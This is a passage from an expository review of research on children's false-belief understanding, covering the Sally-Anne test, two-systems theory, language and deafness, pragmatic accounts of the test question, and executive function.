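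Butterfill and Apperly build the minimal model from simple relations. An individual *encounters* an object when it is in her field, roughly meaning that it is close enough, in front of her and unobstructed. She *registers* an object at a location if and only if she most recently encountered it there. The registration is correct if the object is still at that location. In the model, an individual must register an object correctly to act on it successfully, and if she tries to act on it, she will act as if it were where she registers it.

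Registration is a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person most recently encountered it. Sally most recently encountered her marble in the basket, so an observer that tracks registrations expects her to go there, even after Anne has moved it. The observer predicts her action correctly without representing a belief. Unlike registration, belief depends on how the person thinks of the object. In an example from Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Lucy may believe that the morning star is above the horizon without believing that the evening star is, although they are the same thing. An observer limited to registration cannot draw that distinction.

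The theory therefore predicts "signature limits", mistakes that reveal which system the observer is using. Suppose the marble is red on one side and blue on the other, and Sally, who doesn't know this, wants a blue one. She sees the blue side as it rolls into the basket. It turns round out of her sight and then rolls to the box with its red side towards her. She thinks there are two marbles, a blue one in the basket and a red one in the box, so she will look in the basket. An observer that tracks registrations will wrongly expect her to look in the box, because there is only one marble and she last encountered it on its way there.

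Jason Low and Joseph Watts ran an experiment of this kind with a robot that was red on one side and blue on the other. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked in the correct place when the character was wrong about an object's location. When the character mistook one robot for two, all three groups looked in the wrong place. Yet the four-year-olds and most of the adults answered correctly in words, which suggests that looking and answering drew on different processes. Adults still looked in the wrong place in a follow-up that revealed both colours at the start. This makes it less likely that the original error arose because viewers discovered the second colour late in the sequence and had too little time to update.

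Toddlers showed a similar limit when helping someone. In an experiment that Low and colleagues describe, a man watched a toy rabbit go into a box. Someone took it out, turned it into a carrot and put it back, either in front of him or while he was away. He then saw the carrot move to a second box, and struggled to open the first. He should have thought the rabbit was still in the first box if he had missed the transformation, but known that the box was empty if he had seen it. Most toddlers opened the first box for him in both cases. When the test involved only the object's location, they helped differently depending on what he had seen.

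Adults show the same division when they take another person's perspective. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective-taking, which concerns whether someone sees a thing, from level 2, which concerns how it looks to them. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower and made more mistakes if a figure in the picture could see fewer dots than they could, although the figure's view was irrelevant to the task. Neither adults nor children showed such interference when a numeral looked like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other.

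### One system from infancy

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologists Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon reject the division and hold that one system represents beliefs from infancy onwards. Like Leslie, they blame three-year-olds' failures on the extra demands of verbal tests, which they think looking tests avoid.

The account implies that toddlers should do well with a spoken story if they don't have to answer a question about it, and Scott (2012) tested two-and-a-half-year-olds with two such tasks. It also implies that children should pass an easier version of the traditional test at a younger age. Neuroscience News' *Young Toddlers Can Tell When Others Hold False Beliefs* reports a study by Peipei Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which two-and-a-half-year-olds passed one. Success on either kind of task doesn't rule out a second system, though, because children could succeed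 by tracking where a character last encountered something.

Evidence that infants understand mistakes about identity would be a bigger problem for the two-systems theory. In an experiment by Scott, Baillargeon and a colleague, 17-month-olds watched a thief take a rattling toy while its owner was away and leave a silent one in its place. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't look like the stolen one than when it did. The experimenters concluded that the infants expected the thief to leave a lookalike, so that the owner would mistake it for her own toy.

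Low and colleagues object that the thief would have to be strikingly inept. He could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box instead, and the owner would discover the swap as soon as she shook the lookalike. This objection doesn't explain why the infants looked longer at the mismatched toy. Their stronger objection is that the conditions also differed in ways unrelated to the thief's mind, such as how often toys that looked like the final one had rattled.

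They also say that earlier experiments on identity may show only that infants track which *type* of object someone thinks is present, not whether she mistakes one object for two. The distinction is legitimate, but it makes the theory harder to test, because fewer results would count against the theory if the fast system can handle types as well as locations.

Carruthers argues that some studies made belief attribution in adults look slower than it is, because the delay between cue and question was longer for questions about belief than for questions about reality. Low and colleagues reply that in the study with shorter delays, the character put a marker on the wrong container just before the question. This may have prompted people to think about her belief when they otherwise would not have.

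### Seeing a picture and seeing it upside down

Woo and colleagues tested level 2 perspective-taking in toddlers aged 14 and 15 months. In their first experiment, a man in a video sat facing the toddler, with photographs of two faces between them. One face was upright for him and upside down for the toddler, and the other was the reverse. He always reached for the same kind, for example the face that was upright for him. He then moved to the toddler's side and turned round, so that both saw the pictures the same way, and reached for each kind in turn.

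A toddler who understood how the faces had looked to him should have expected him to keep choosing upright ones, and looked longer when he didn't. But the 20 toddlers looked longer when he stuck to his earlier preference (18.8 seconds on average) than when he departed from it (16.1 seconds). They had apparently taken his goal to be the kind of face he had reached for as it looked to *them*.

The second experiment used the same room and movements, but with screens placed so that each of them could see only one of the pictures. The toddlers looked longer when the man switched between pictures he could see and pictures he couldn't (21.2 seconds against 16.9). They had kept track of what he could see when he changed sides, so confusion about his moving is very unlikely to explain their failure in the first experiment.

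Woo and colleagues then tried to make the harder task easier:

- The man turned the pictures round, to show that their orientation mattered to him.
- He sat at the side, so that neither face had looked upright to the toddler.
- Drawings replaced the faces, and looked like a duck from one side and a rabbit from the other.
- In a live version, the toddler moved to the man's side of the room instead.

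Toddlers did not interpret the agent's actions from his point of view in any of the seven experiments on orientation, which tested 206 children in all. In six, they significantly favoured their own point of view. In the seventh, where he had sat at the side and reached for faces, they looked equally long at both actions. The differences in looking time were only about one to three seconds, and several barely reached statistical significance, but the researchers had preregistered their methods and analyses, and the pattern kept recurring.

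The two-systems theory predicts this result. The result also counts against a general altercentric bias in infants, in which another person's perspective influences their own. It does not refute Carruthers, Scott and Baillargeon, because a toddler could have the concept of belief and still be unable to work out how a picture looks from the other side. That explanation is less convincing for the duck-rabbit experiment in which toddlers first watched the drawings rotate, and for the live experiment, in which they had just seen pictures from the man's side.

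Four- and five-year-olds who saw some of the same videos and answered questions did take account of the man's view, in 67% of their answers about the faces and in 28 of 34 predictions about the duck and the rabbit. They were older than the toddlers and also responded in a different way, so either difference could explain their success. Woo and colleagues also note that the man never spoke to the toddlers or engaged with them. Toddlers may do better when a person communicates how things look to her.

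### How much of the dispute is about words

Josef Perner would accept much of this evidence and still deny that toddlers or monkeys have a theory of mind. In his view, young children relate people to real and imagined situations and can predict a good deal that way, but they lack the understanding of misrepresentation that he requires. Others who reserve the term for this understanding think it separates real thinking about minds from keeping track of who has been in contact with what.

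Some evidence suggests that children come to understand different kinds of false belief together. Low and colleagues report that when four-year-olds begin to pass standard false-belief tests, they also begin to understand that someone can mistake one object for two. Merely learning a rule about where people look would not explain why both abilities appear together. But Premack and Woodruff's original definition of theory of mind covered purpose and knowledge as well as belief, so a chimpanzee that knows what others know can also be said to have one.

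If Phillips says that a monkey attributes knowledge to Sally and Perner says that it only relates her to a situation, they may still expect the same behaviour from the monkey. In that case, they disagree about what to call the monkey's ability. Other disagreements are about what an observer will do, as three versions of the marble story show.

| What the observer tracks | Anne moves the marble to the box while Sally is away | Anne takes it out of the basket and puts it back | Sally wants a blue marble and takes the two-coloured one for two |
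|---|---|---|---|
| What Sally is aware of | No prediction | No prediction | Box |
| Where she last encountered it | Basket | Basket | Box |
| What she believes | Basket | Basket | Basket |

Infants or apes that reliably expected Sally to go to the basket in the first version would be doing more than tracking awareness, whatever we called the extra ability. Only the third version separates registration from belief, but most nonverbal false-belief tests have resembled the first.

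## The language the test requires

An observer of the marble stories above only has to watch, but a child who takes the Sally-Anne test must also follow a spoken story and answer a spoken question about it.

Besides following the story, the child has to tell "will" from "should" in the question "Where will Sally look for her marble?", as Bloom and German pointed out. The child must also know that "look for" differs from "look at", because people often look for a thing where it isn't. Some experimenters instead ask "Where does Sally think her marble is?", which puts a clause about the marble inside a question about Sally. The child also has to work out why an adult who watched Anne move the marble is asking about it. The adult may want to check that the child was paying attention, get her to help Sally, or hear what Sally will do.

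Psychologists disagree about what this dependence on language means. Some think children need language only to take the test. A three-year-old may understand that Sally is mistaken but misinterpret the question and answer "the box", so verbal tests underestimate toddlers. Others think learning a language helps children form the idea of a false belief. On this view, a child with very little language would fail any fair test of that idea, and a toddler's failure on a verbal test may correctly show that the child lacks it. Both views could be partly right.

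### How language and false-belief scores go together

Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) pooled 104 studies of 8,891 typically developing children. Those with better language tended to do better on false-belief tests, and this remained true when the researchers took age into account. The strength of the link depended on how a study measured language, as the figures reported by de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, show:

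| Language measure | Share of the variation in false-belief scores | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for complements (reporting what someone wrongly said) | 44% | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 29% | 0.54 |
| General language | 27% | 0.52 |
| Semantics | 23% | 0.48 |
| Receptive vocabulary (words the child understands) | 12% | 0.35 |

The order of the top rows is uncertain. Stanzione and Schick (2014), in *Environmental Language Factors in Theory of Mind Development*, note that syntax, semantics and memory for complements did not differ significantly, because so few studies had examined each.

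In studies that tested the same children more than once, early language predicted later false-belief scores more strongly than early false-belief scores predicted later language. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* describes a longitudinal study in which early syntax predicted later theory-of-mind scores even after the researchers controlled for earlier scores, while early theory of mind did not predict later language. We would expect this pattern if language builds the concept of false belief, but also if language only helps children understand the test question, because a child whose language improves in the autumn will understand the question better in the spring.

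### False statements inside true sentences

Jill and Peter de Villiers have proposed that one piece of grammar, the complement, is especially important. A complement is a clause that completes the meaning of a verb, like the words after "thinks" in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". The marble is actually in the box, so the complement is false, but the whole sentence is true. Many other ways of joining clauses don't allow this. "Sally left after she put the marble in the basket" is true only if she did put it there. Describing a mistaken belief requires putting a false statement inside a true sentence, which verbs of speaking and thinking allow.

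On this theory, children learn much of the structure from hearing people talk about what someone said. A child who hears "You said the gate was shut, but it's open!" can compare the earlier statement with the facts. She can't do this as directly with a thought, because she can't hear it. Once she has mastered the structure with "say", she can use it with "think". The structure then lets her keep Sally's version of events separate from her own while she reasons about what Sally will do. Since the theory is about how the child reasons, it applies even to the question "Where will Sally look?", which contains no complement.

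To test whether children have mastered complements, experimenters tell them, for example, that a woman said she had found her slipper, and then show them that it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman *said* she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer. Four- and five-year-olds say "slipper". A tendency to report what really happened doesn't fully explain the error, because three-year-olds make it with statements but not with instructions, which can't be true or false. When they hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep, they correctly report what she told him to do. When they hear instead that Anna said he *was playing* in the garden, they report that she said he was sleeping.

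Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed 28 preschoolers for a year and found that the children began to pass false-belief tests systematically after they had mastered complements. They had expected that children would need to understand false beliefs before they could handle false complements. In the de Villierses' newer study of 258 children, mastery of complements also predicted false-belief scores, as did vocabulary and self-control.

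A simpler possible explanation for these results is that the complement test resembles a false-belief test. In both, the child must report a character's false statement or belief while knowing the truth. A Dutch study removed this conflict by asking children what different people had said when nobody knew the facts, and complement scores no longer correlated with false-belief scores. But an English study by Silke Brandt and colleagues, which also avoided contradicting what the character said, did find a connection.

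Findings from other languages also challenge the theory. German uses the same kind of clause after "want" as after "think", roughly "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed". Perner and colleagues (2003) found that German-speaking children understood sentences with "want" well before those with "say" or "think". If the grammar were the obstacle, the verb should have made little difference. The de Villierses could reply that what someone wants isn't a claim about the facts and so can't be false, but that would mean the truth or falsity of the clause matters as well as its grammar. In Cantonese, which has almost no surface markers of complements, children did surprisingly badly on the complement test even at six, and they did not seem to need to master it before understanding false belief.

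A later meta-analysis by Jeffrey Farrar and colleagues compared complements with general language in 18 studies. General language was the better-supported explanation in ten of them, six of which were in Cantonese or Korean. Complements may still help English-speaking children, but the evidence that all children need them is weak.

### Teaching children to talk about mistakes

To test whether language causes better scores, Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) randomly assigned sixty preschoolers who had failed both false-belief and complement tests to one of three kinds of training. Children trained on sentences about what someone had said improved on both complement and theory-of-mind tests. Those trained on false belief improved on theory-of-mind tests but not on complements. A control group learned relative clauses, as in "the girl who has the marble", and did not improve on theory-of-mind tests.

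Practice with complements raised children's false-belief scores, while practice with another kind of embedded clause did not. But children trained on false belief also raised their scores without getting better at complements, so mastering complements isn't the only way to improve.

Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) tried to separate the effects of grammar and conversation. Some three-year-olds handled deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another, while an adult talked about the change without using words for mental states. Other children heard complement sentences but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved, so conversation evidently helped even without complement sentences. Children who got both improved most, while children who saw the deceptive objects without the accompanying language did not improve.

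Neither experiment shows that the children acquired a new concept. A child who has practised saying what a character said, rather than what was true, may have learned what kind of answer adults want when a story contains a mistake. Some training studies have found no effect specific to complements. Even if training gives children the concept, most children may acquire it another way. To distinguish having the concept from being able to take the test, researchers need children who have had little language and a test that uses few words.

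### Deaf children and tests with few words

About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom do not sign fluently. These children often get little language in their early years that they can fully take in, even if they later learn to sign. Deaf children of deaf parents see fluent signing from birth. Comparing the two groups can show whether a delay comes from deafness or from a lack of early language.

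Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, compared 176 deaf children aged roughly four to eight with 42 hearing children. Some of the deaf children used American Sign Language and others used spoken English. The children took standard false-belief tests and tests with few or no words. In one picture test of the second kind, which de Villiers and de Villiers describe, a character replaces the Play-Doh in its container with worms, and a second character doesn't see this. The child chooses a picture to put in the second character's thought bubble.

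Deaf children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children on both verbal and low-verbal tests. Deaf children with hearing parents were delayed on both, whether they signed or spoke, and only about half passed at around age seven. According to Stanzione and Schick, none of the deaf groups did better on the low-verbal tests than on the verbal ones.

Deaf children with hearing parents did not catch up on false-belief tests when pictures replaced most of the words. The pictures were not too hard for deaf children in general, since those with deaf parents did well on them. This counts against the view that children need language only to understand the test. On that view, deaf children with hearing parents should fail when they have to understand a complicated story, but catch up when the test uses few words.

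The language in a false-belief test does make it somewhat harder. *Family Influences on the Cognitive Development of Profoundly Deaf Children* reports that Figueras-Costa and Harris (2001) gave a nonverbal test to 24 deaf children aged four to eleven. The children did better on it than on standard tests, but still worse than hearing children. A study by Carol Miller, which Stanzione and Schick review, found a larger benefit from simpler language in five-year-olds with specific language impairment, a difficulty with language that neither deafness nor low intelligence explains. They did as well as other children their age when the false-belief questions were simple, and worse when the wording was complicated. These children may have understood false belief but had trouble with the sentences. Younger children with a similar level of language did poorly even on the simple questions.

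Deaf children with hearing parents can miss out on conversation about the mind as well as grammar. Moeller and Schick (2006) found that hearing mothers who signed with their deaf children talked as much overall as mothers of hearing children, but less about what people think, want and feel. The mothers who signed better had children with a more mature theory of mind. *Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) compared deaf children who had signed from birth with later signers, using pictures of thoughts to keep the verbal demands low. The early signers did better even when the two groups had similar scores on a test of understanding signs. This difference is hard to explain by the children's grammar at the time of testing, which suggests that early conversation contributes separately.

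Even a low-verbal test involves communication. The experimenter still explains the task and wants an answer, and the child has to understand that a thought bubble shows what somebody thinks. Deaf children with hearing parents may have less practice with such conventions. Training trials reduce this problem but may not remove it. In another study by the de Villierses, orally educated deaf children did as well as hearing children at games of deception but far worse on low-verbal false-belief tests. A child can win some of these games by learning what to hide from an opponent, without thinking about what the opponent believes. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from a failed picture test that a child knows little about other people.

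Meristo and colleagues (2012) used a test with no question. They showed cartoons to infants aged 17 to 26 months and recorded where they looked before a character began to search. Hearing infants looked more often than deaf infants with hearing parents towards the place where a mistaken character should search. The groups did not differ significantly when the character had a true belief. Even hearing children have not mastered false complements at this age, so that mastery can hardly explain the difference. Conversation might, since hearing mothers of deaf toddlers use fewer words for mental states. But the study was small, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating results that rely on this kind of looking. The difference is also hard to explain if infants normally predict a mistaken person's actions without help from language, as many researchers believe.

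### A new language in Nicaragua

The deaf children in these studies were still growing up, and their language was still improving. Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied adults and adolescents in Nicaragua, where deaf pupils had created a new sign language after schools brought them together. The first generation had only an early form of it, with few signs for mental states. Later pupils learned from them and expanded the language, so younger signers often had a richer language than older ones.

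Adults who had grown up with the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language did poorly on a low-verbal false-belief test, while younger signers did better. When Pyers and Senghas returned two years later, some of the older signers had begun to use more signs for mental states, and their false-belief scores had risen too.

Age and social experience alone were evidently not enough for these adults to pass the test. Because the same individuals improved, a fixed difference between the generations is also an unlikely explanation. But the study was small, and nobody assigned the participants to learn new signs. Those who learned more signs may also have spent more time in conversation, which could have helped them in other ways. Pyers and Senghas also measured vocabulary for mental states, so their results don't show that complements in particular made the difference.

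These adults failed the picture test despite having dealt with friends, relatives and rivals for more than twenty years. The test may therefore miss much of the mindreading people use in everyday life, such as tracking what others want and know. Their failure is less convincing as evidence that the test misses an understanding of false belief, because the younger signers took the same test and did better.

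None of this evidence shows that every kind of mindreading requires language. In *The primate origins of human social cognition*, Bettle and Rosati point out that language may help children develop an ability without being necessary for it. They propose testing this with animals, since no animal without language should have an ability that strictly requires it. On their reading, other primates track goals, lines of sight and knowledge, so these abilities can develop without language. Whether the same is true of tracking false beliefs depends on the results of experiments with apes.

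### Adults who have lost their grammar

Varley and Siegal (2000) studied a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. He understood many single words but could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. He still passed false-belief tests that used very few words, which he should have failed if thinking about beliefs meant silently putting together sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Varley, Siegal and Want reported a second patient like him in 2001.

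Two patients who could reason about false beliefs without working grammar are enough to refute the claim that nobody can. But two cases are too few to show how often the ability survives, and both patients still knew some words and may have had some sense of what "thinks" means.

Brain imaging of healthy adults also indicates that mindreading relies mainly on regions other than those that process language. Shain, Fedorenko and colleagues (2023) examined scans of 151 people. They located each person's language regions, then measured how these regions responded to stories about false beliefs and to comparison stories that did not involve beliefs. The language regions responded more strongly to the belief stories, but differences in the wording of the two sets largely explained this. The language regions showed no such effect during a nonverbal task that involved thinking about minds.

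These findings rule out the strong theory that mature reasoning about belief takes place in the language system. They don't show how the ability developed, because both patients had normal language until adulthood and could have used it to acquire the ability. Together with the evidence from Nicaragua, the aphasia cases suggest that language helps people acquire an understanding of false belief, which they can then use without much grammar. A defender of early competence could accept the adult evidence and still deny that language helps people acquire the concept, because someone who had it before learning to talk would also keep it after a stroke.

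### What the speaker wants to know

A child can know every word of a question and still mistake its purpose. For example, "Can you reach the salt?" is usually a request for the salt. *Pragmatics* is the study of how people use context to work out what a speaker means, and several psychologists and philosophers think three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne test for pragmatic reasons.

Siegal and Beattie (1991) made the simplest change to the question by asking where the character would look *first*, and three-year-olds did considerably better. The usual question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?", does not specify which search the experimenter has in mind. Sally will look in the basket, find it empty, and may then look in the box, so a child who says "the box" could be thinking of the search that succeeds. Saçkes, Işıtan and colleagues (2026), in *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in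 their understanding*, report that Lewis and Osborne (1990) found a similar benefit on the Smarties test when they specified the time before the child saw inside.

Adding "first" may help for the wrong reason, because it suggests that the first search will fail and a second will follow. A child who picks up this hint can choose the empty container without considering what Sally believes. When Wellman and colleagues pooled the data, they also found that making the time explicit helped older preschoolers but not the youngest. Misunderstanding which search the experimenter means may explain some errors around the age when children begin to pass, but it doesn't explain why younger children fail so consistently.

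Helming, Strickland and Jacob propose a broader explanation, that the child has to follow two people's purposes at once. She watches Sally as an onlooker, but also has to work out what the experimenter wants when he addresses her. His question mentions the marble, which draws her attention to where it really is. Young children also like to help, and Sally needs to know that the marble is in the box. The child may therefore hear "Where will Sally look?" as "Where should Sally look?" and name the box to help Sally.

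The explanation predicts that children will do better if the experimenter keeps their attention on the character and doesn't mention the object. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2013) gave three-year-olds a toy figure and asked them to act out what would happen next. Most of the children passed. But Priewasser, Perner and colleagues (2020) found no difference in children's performance between an acted-out test and a standard one. The wish to help is also a poor explanation for one mistake on the Smarties test. Three-year-olds say "pencils" even when asked what they themselves thought was in the tube, when they have nobody to advise.

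Westra's account explains that case better. He thinks that young children seldom hear adults discuss beliefs as beliefs, so they don't expect a question to be about one. Adults do often ask children to show what they know, with questions such as "What colour is this?". A three-year-old may therefore think the experimenter is asking where the marble is or what is in the tube, and answer that question correctly. As children gain experience of conversations about what people think, they learn to recognise questions about beliefs. This would also explain why deaf children with hearing parents are late to pass even low-verbal tests, since these still require them to understand what the experimenter wants. The account has more difficulty with the deaf infants, because they weren't asked any questions.

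Some experimenters ask "Where does he think it is?" instead of "Where will he look?", which poses an obvious problem for Westra. Children should be able to tell from the word "think" that the question is about a belief, but they do no better with it. Westra can answer that the word is a poor clue. In English, "I think it's a dog" usually means "It may be a dog", and young children seem to learn "I think" as a way of saying "maybe". They could then hear a question about what Sally thinks as a question about where the marble is. Brandt and colleagues found that only third-person complements, as in "she thinks", were associated with false-belief scores in English. In Mandarin, where parents seldom use "I think" to mean "maybe", it made no difference whether the sentence was about "I" or "she".

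### A verb for thinking wrongly

Turkish offers a clearer clue. The verb *düşünmek* means to think, while *sanmak* means to think something that is false. Saçkes and colleagues gave preschoolers in Türkiye a version of the Smarties test, with crayons in a chocolate box, and asked each child about her own earlier belief and another child's. The first study had 316 children with an average age of about four and a half, though a third group in it heard a different mix of wordings. The second had 177 children who were five on average. The children answered correctly as follows:

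| Question | "Think" | "Falsely think" |
|---|---|---|
| First study: the child's own earlier belief | 43% | 68% |
| First study: another child's belief | 29% | 49% |
| Second study: the child's own earlier belief | 66% | 74% |
| Second study: another child's belief | 51% | 55% |

In the first study, "falsely think" reliably helped children report their own earlier belief. The differences between wordings were not statistically significant for questions about another child's belief. In the second study, wording made no reliable difference overall, but four-year-olds averaged 58% correct across the two questions with "falsely think" and 39% with "think".

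The verb seems to help younger children somewhat, but it should have helped far more if they failed mainly because they did not realise that the question was about a mistaken belief. Even with "falsely think", only about half answered correctly about another child. Saçkes and colleagues suggest that the neutral verb may make the question odd, since everyone present knows that the other child is mistaken and Turkish has a verb for believing something false. They haven't yet tested this explanation, which resembles one for the true-belief errors of older children. The verb may also help children answer correctly without understanding why anyone would hold the false belief, because it rules out crayons and the picture on the box suggests the right answer.

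Pragmatic accounts also have difficulty saying what counts as an auxiliary demand. Many theorists follow the philosopher Paul Grice in holding that understanding a speaker means recognising what she intends to communicate. If so, a child who misreads the experimenter's purpose would be making a mistake about a mental state. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, find that pragmatic skills and theory of mind are less closely connected than this suggests. The connection varies with age, task and group, and some pragmatic skills in children from three to about nine appear to be fairly independent of theory-of-mind scores. Even if Grice is right, a child who misunderstands what the experimenter wants may still know what Sally believes.

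## The self-control and memory the test requires

A child who understands the question about Sally must still set aside her own knowledge that the marble is in the box to answer "the basket". Many psychologists think three-year-olds fail at this step because their executive function is immature, so a child may know what Sally believes and still name the box.

The work has roughly four steps:

1. During the story, the child works out that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, and remembers this along with the marble's real location.
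2. When the experimenter asks where Sally will look, she keeps the question in mind while she searches for an answer.
3. She suppresses the answer "the box".
4. She selects "the basket" and says it or points to it.

The first two steps depend on working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. The third depends on inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a strong response.

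Nobody is sure why children are so tempted to answer "the box". Scott, Roby and Smith list several possibilities in *False-belief understanding in the first years of life*. Children's own beliefs may be more salient to them than Sally's, or the word "marble" may draw their attention to where the marble is. They may also misread the question, or adopt the experimenter's point of view instead of Sally's. Some of these are the pragmatic explanations discussed earlier, so pragmatics and self-control are not strict rivals. A misleading question could produce the wrong answer that the child then has to suppress.

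### A true belief by default

Alan Leslie and his colleagues have the best-known model of the third step. They propose that the child's mindreading system produces two candidates for Sally's belief, that the marble is in the box and that it is in the basket. People's beliefs are usually true, so the system treats the true candidate as the default. The child can attribute the false belief only if a selection process inhibits this default, and in a three-year-old that process is too weak.

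On this model, a young child almost never overrides the default, which would explain why she scores below chance. But a child who thinks that people always look where things actually are would score just as badly, so low scores alone cannot confirm the model.

The model also predicts that children should be much less drawn to the wrong answer if Anne takes the marble away to an unknown place, because they then have no definite true location to suppress. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, report that children between three and a half and four often pass such versions, while younger children improve only to chance.

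Another prediction concerns things that people want to avoid. Suppose there is a spider in the basket, and Sally wants to put her marble wherever the spider isn't. While she is out, the spider crawls into the box. Sally will now put her marble in the box. To predict this, the child has to set aside where the spider really is, then reject the place where Sally thinks it is. If both steps use inhibition, this should be harder than the ordinary false-belief test, and children do make more mistakes on it. *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development* (Apperly, Samson and Humphreys, 2009) describes an experiment by German and Hehman in which adults were also slower and less accurate when a character had a false belief and wanted to avoid something than when she had a true belief and wanted to get it. The size of this difference varied with people's inhibitory control and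 general processing speed. The experiment could not show whether they needed inhibition to infer the belief, to remember it or to use it in an answer.

### What the correlation could mean

Children with better executive function tend to do better on false-belief tests. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association. The association was similar across cultures and largely consistent across tests of executive function, but varied with the type of false-belief test. An earlier, much smaller meta-analysis by Perner and Lang found an effect size of 1.08, which *Theory of Mind and Self-Control* (Perner, Lang and Kloo, 2002) calls strong.

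Psychologists have explained the association in three main ways:

- **Expression.** Children already have the concept of false belief, and need executive function to show it on a test.
- **Emergence.** Children need executive function to acquire the concept. A child who cannot turn her attention away from where the marble is may never notice that people sometimes act on a different view of things.
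- **A shared cause.** Something else improves both abilities. It might be the maturing of a brain region that serves both, or a new capacity for complex reasoning.

Douglas Frye, Philip Zelazo and Tibor Palfai proposed that performance on false-belief tests and tests of executive function has a shared cause, the ability to reason with one "if" inside another. Psychologists often measure executive function with a card-sorting game in which a child sorts pictures by colour, then sorts the same pictures by shape. She needs a rule like "if we are playing the shape game, then if it's a rabbit, it goes here". The Sally-Anne test arguably needs a similar rule, such as "if we are talking about Sally's view, then if she wants the marble, she goes to the basket".

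Apperly and colleagues compare two possible roles of executive function to scaffolding and cement. If it is like scaffolding, which is needed only during construction, children need it to acquire the concept of belief, but adults could manage without it. If it is like cement, which stays in the walls, adults still depend on it whenever they reason about beliefs.

Devine and Hughes also found that early executive function predicted later false-belief scores, but early false-belief scores did not predict later executive function. This counts against Perner's idea that children gain self-control by coming to understand their own minds. It fits both expression and emergence, because a child with good self-control at three will probably still have it at four, when it could help her either to understand false belief or to pass the test. Devine and Hughes favour a hybrid in which executive function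 helps with both.

Li and Leung (2024) note in *The roles of language and executive function* that Chinese preschoolers are ahead of American ones in executive function but not in theory of mind. This is hard to explain if self-control is the main obstacle. Defenders of the emergence account can reply that self-control only enables children to learn from social experience, which they also need. Setoh and colleagues, defending the expression account, answer that inhibition is only one of the test's demands. They cite a large study of Chinese preschoolers in which working memory predicted false-belief scores and inhibition did not.

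### Explaining a mistake instead of predicting it

If the pull of the marble's real location causes the correlation with executive function, the correlation should be much weaker for a false-belief test without that pull. Perner and colleagues tested this with 56 Austrian children aged three to six. In their stories, identical twins put a ball in one of two boxes. One twin leaves to drink milk, and his brother plays with the ball and puts it in the other box. When the twins come back to fetch the ball, one goes to the wrong box. The experimenter asks why and offers two answers, that he had stayed and played with the ball or that he had left to drink milk.

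A child asked to explain a story character's mistake doesn't have to predict anything, since she has already seen him make it. Children who failed ordinary prediction questions seemed to guess, showing no strong preference for the wrong explanation. Yet card-sorting scores correlated at 0.65 both with choosing the right explanation and with predicting where a mistaken character would look. After the researchers controlled for age, vocabulary and memory for the story, the correlations were 0.47 for explaining and 0.40 for predicting.

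An earlier experiment with twins, by Robinson and Mitchell, had suggested that explaining is much easier than predicting. In one sample, 67% of children chose the right explanation but only 15% predicted correctly. Perner and colleagues attribute nearly all of this gap to lucky guesses, but they overcorrect for guessing. If children who don't understand are right half the time, a score of 67% implies that 34% understood (34 plus half of the remaining 66), which is more than twice 15%. In the Austrian study, the same correction reduces the 71% of correct explanations to about 42%, compared with 59% correct predictions. So explaining was no easier there, though it may have been in the earlier experiment.

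A second study, with 73 children, used ordinary stories and asked an open question about why the character went to the wrong place. Card sorting correlated at 0.60 with explaining the character's mistake and 0.39 with predicting it. Only the correlation with explaining remained after statistical controls. The children also played a game in which they pressed a switch for a yellow square and held back for a red one. Their success at holding back accounted for almost none of the link between card sorting and performance on the false-belief tasks.

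These results are good evidence against the simplest expression account, in which children understand Sally's belief but can't resist naming the real location. They are weaker evidence against expression accounts in general, because the twins' story is complicated and may demand as much working memory as the standard one. The switch game was also so easy, with children holding back correctly 88% of the time on average, that there was little variation to correlate with anything. But other studies have found a similar pattern with different games. Tests of merely resisting a temptation correlate only weakly with false-belief scores, while tests that require children to suppress one response and produce a conflicting one correlate strongly. In one popular test of the second kind, the child has to say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun.

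### Similar problems without a belief

Researchers can also use a task that makes the same demands as the Sally-Anne test but doesn't involve a belief. In the false-photograph test, which Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990, an experimenter takes an instant photograph of a toy, moves the toy while the picture develops, and asks where the toy is in the picture. Three-year-olds tend to name the toy's new location. Autistic children who fail false-belief tests usually pass this one. This suggests that three-year-olds have a general difficulty with such problems, while autistic children's difficulty is more specific to beliefs.

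The match between the two tests is imperfect because the photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the toy was, whereas Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. The false road sign in the earlier experiment by Schidelko and colleagues is a closer match, since a sign is supposed to show how things are now. In *Solving belief problems*, Roth and Leslie (1998) used a "screens" test designed to make the same problem-solving demands as a false-belief test without asking about anyone's beliefs. Three-year-olds had trouble with it too.

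Questions about what might have been cause a similar problem. If an experimenter asks, "If Anne hadn't moved the marble, where would it be?", the child can answer without considering anyone's belief, but the answer still has to conflict with the facts. Kevin Riggs and colleagues found in 1998 that young children often answer such questions by saying how things really are, and that children who do this also tend to fail false-belief tests.

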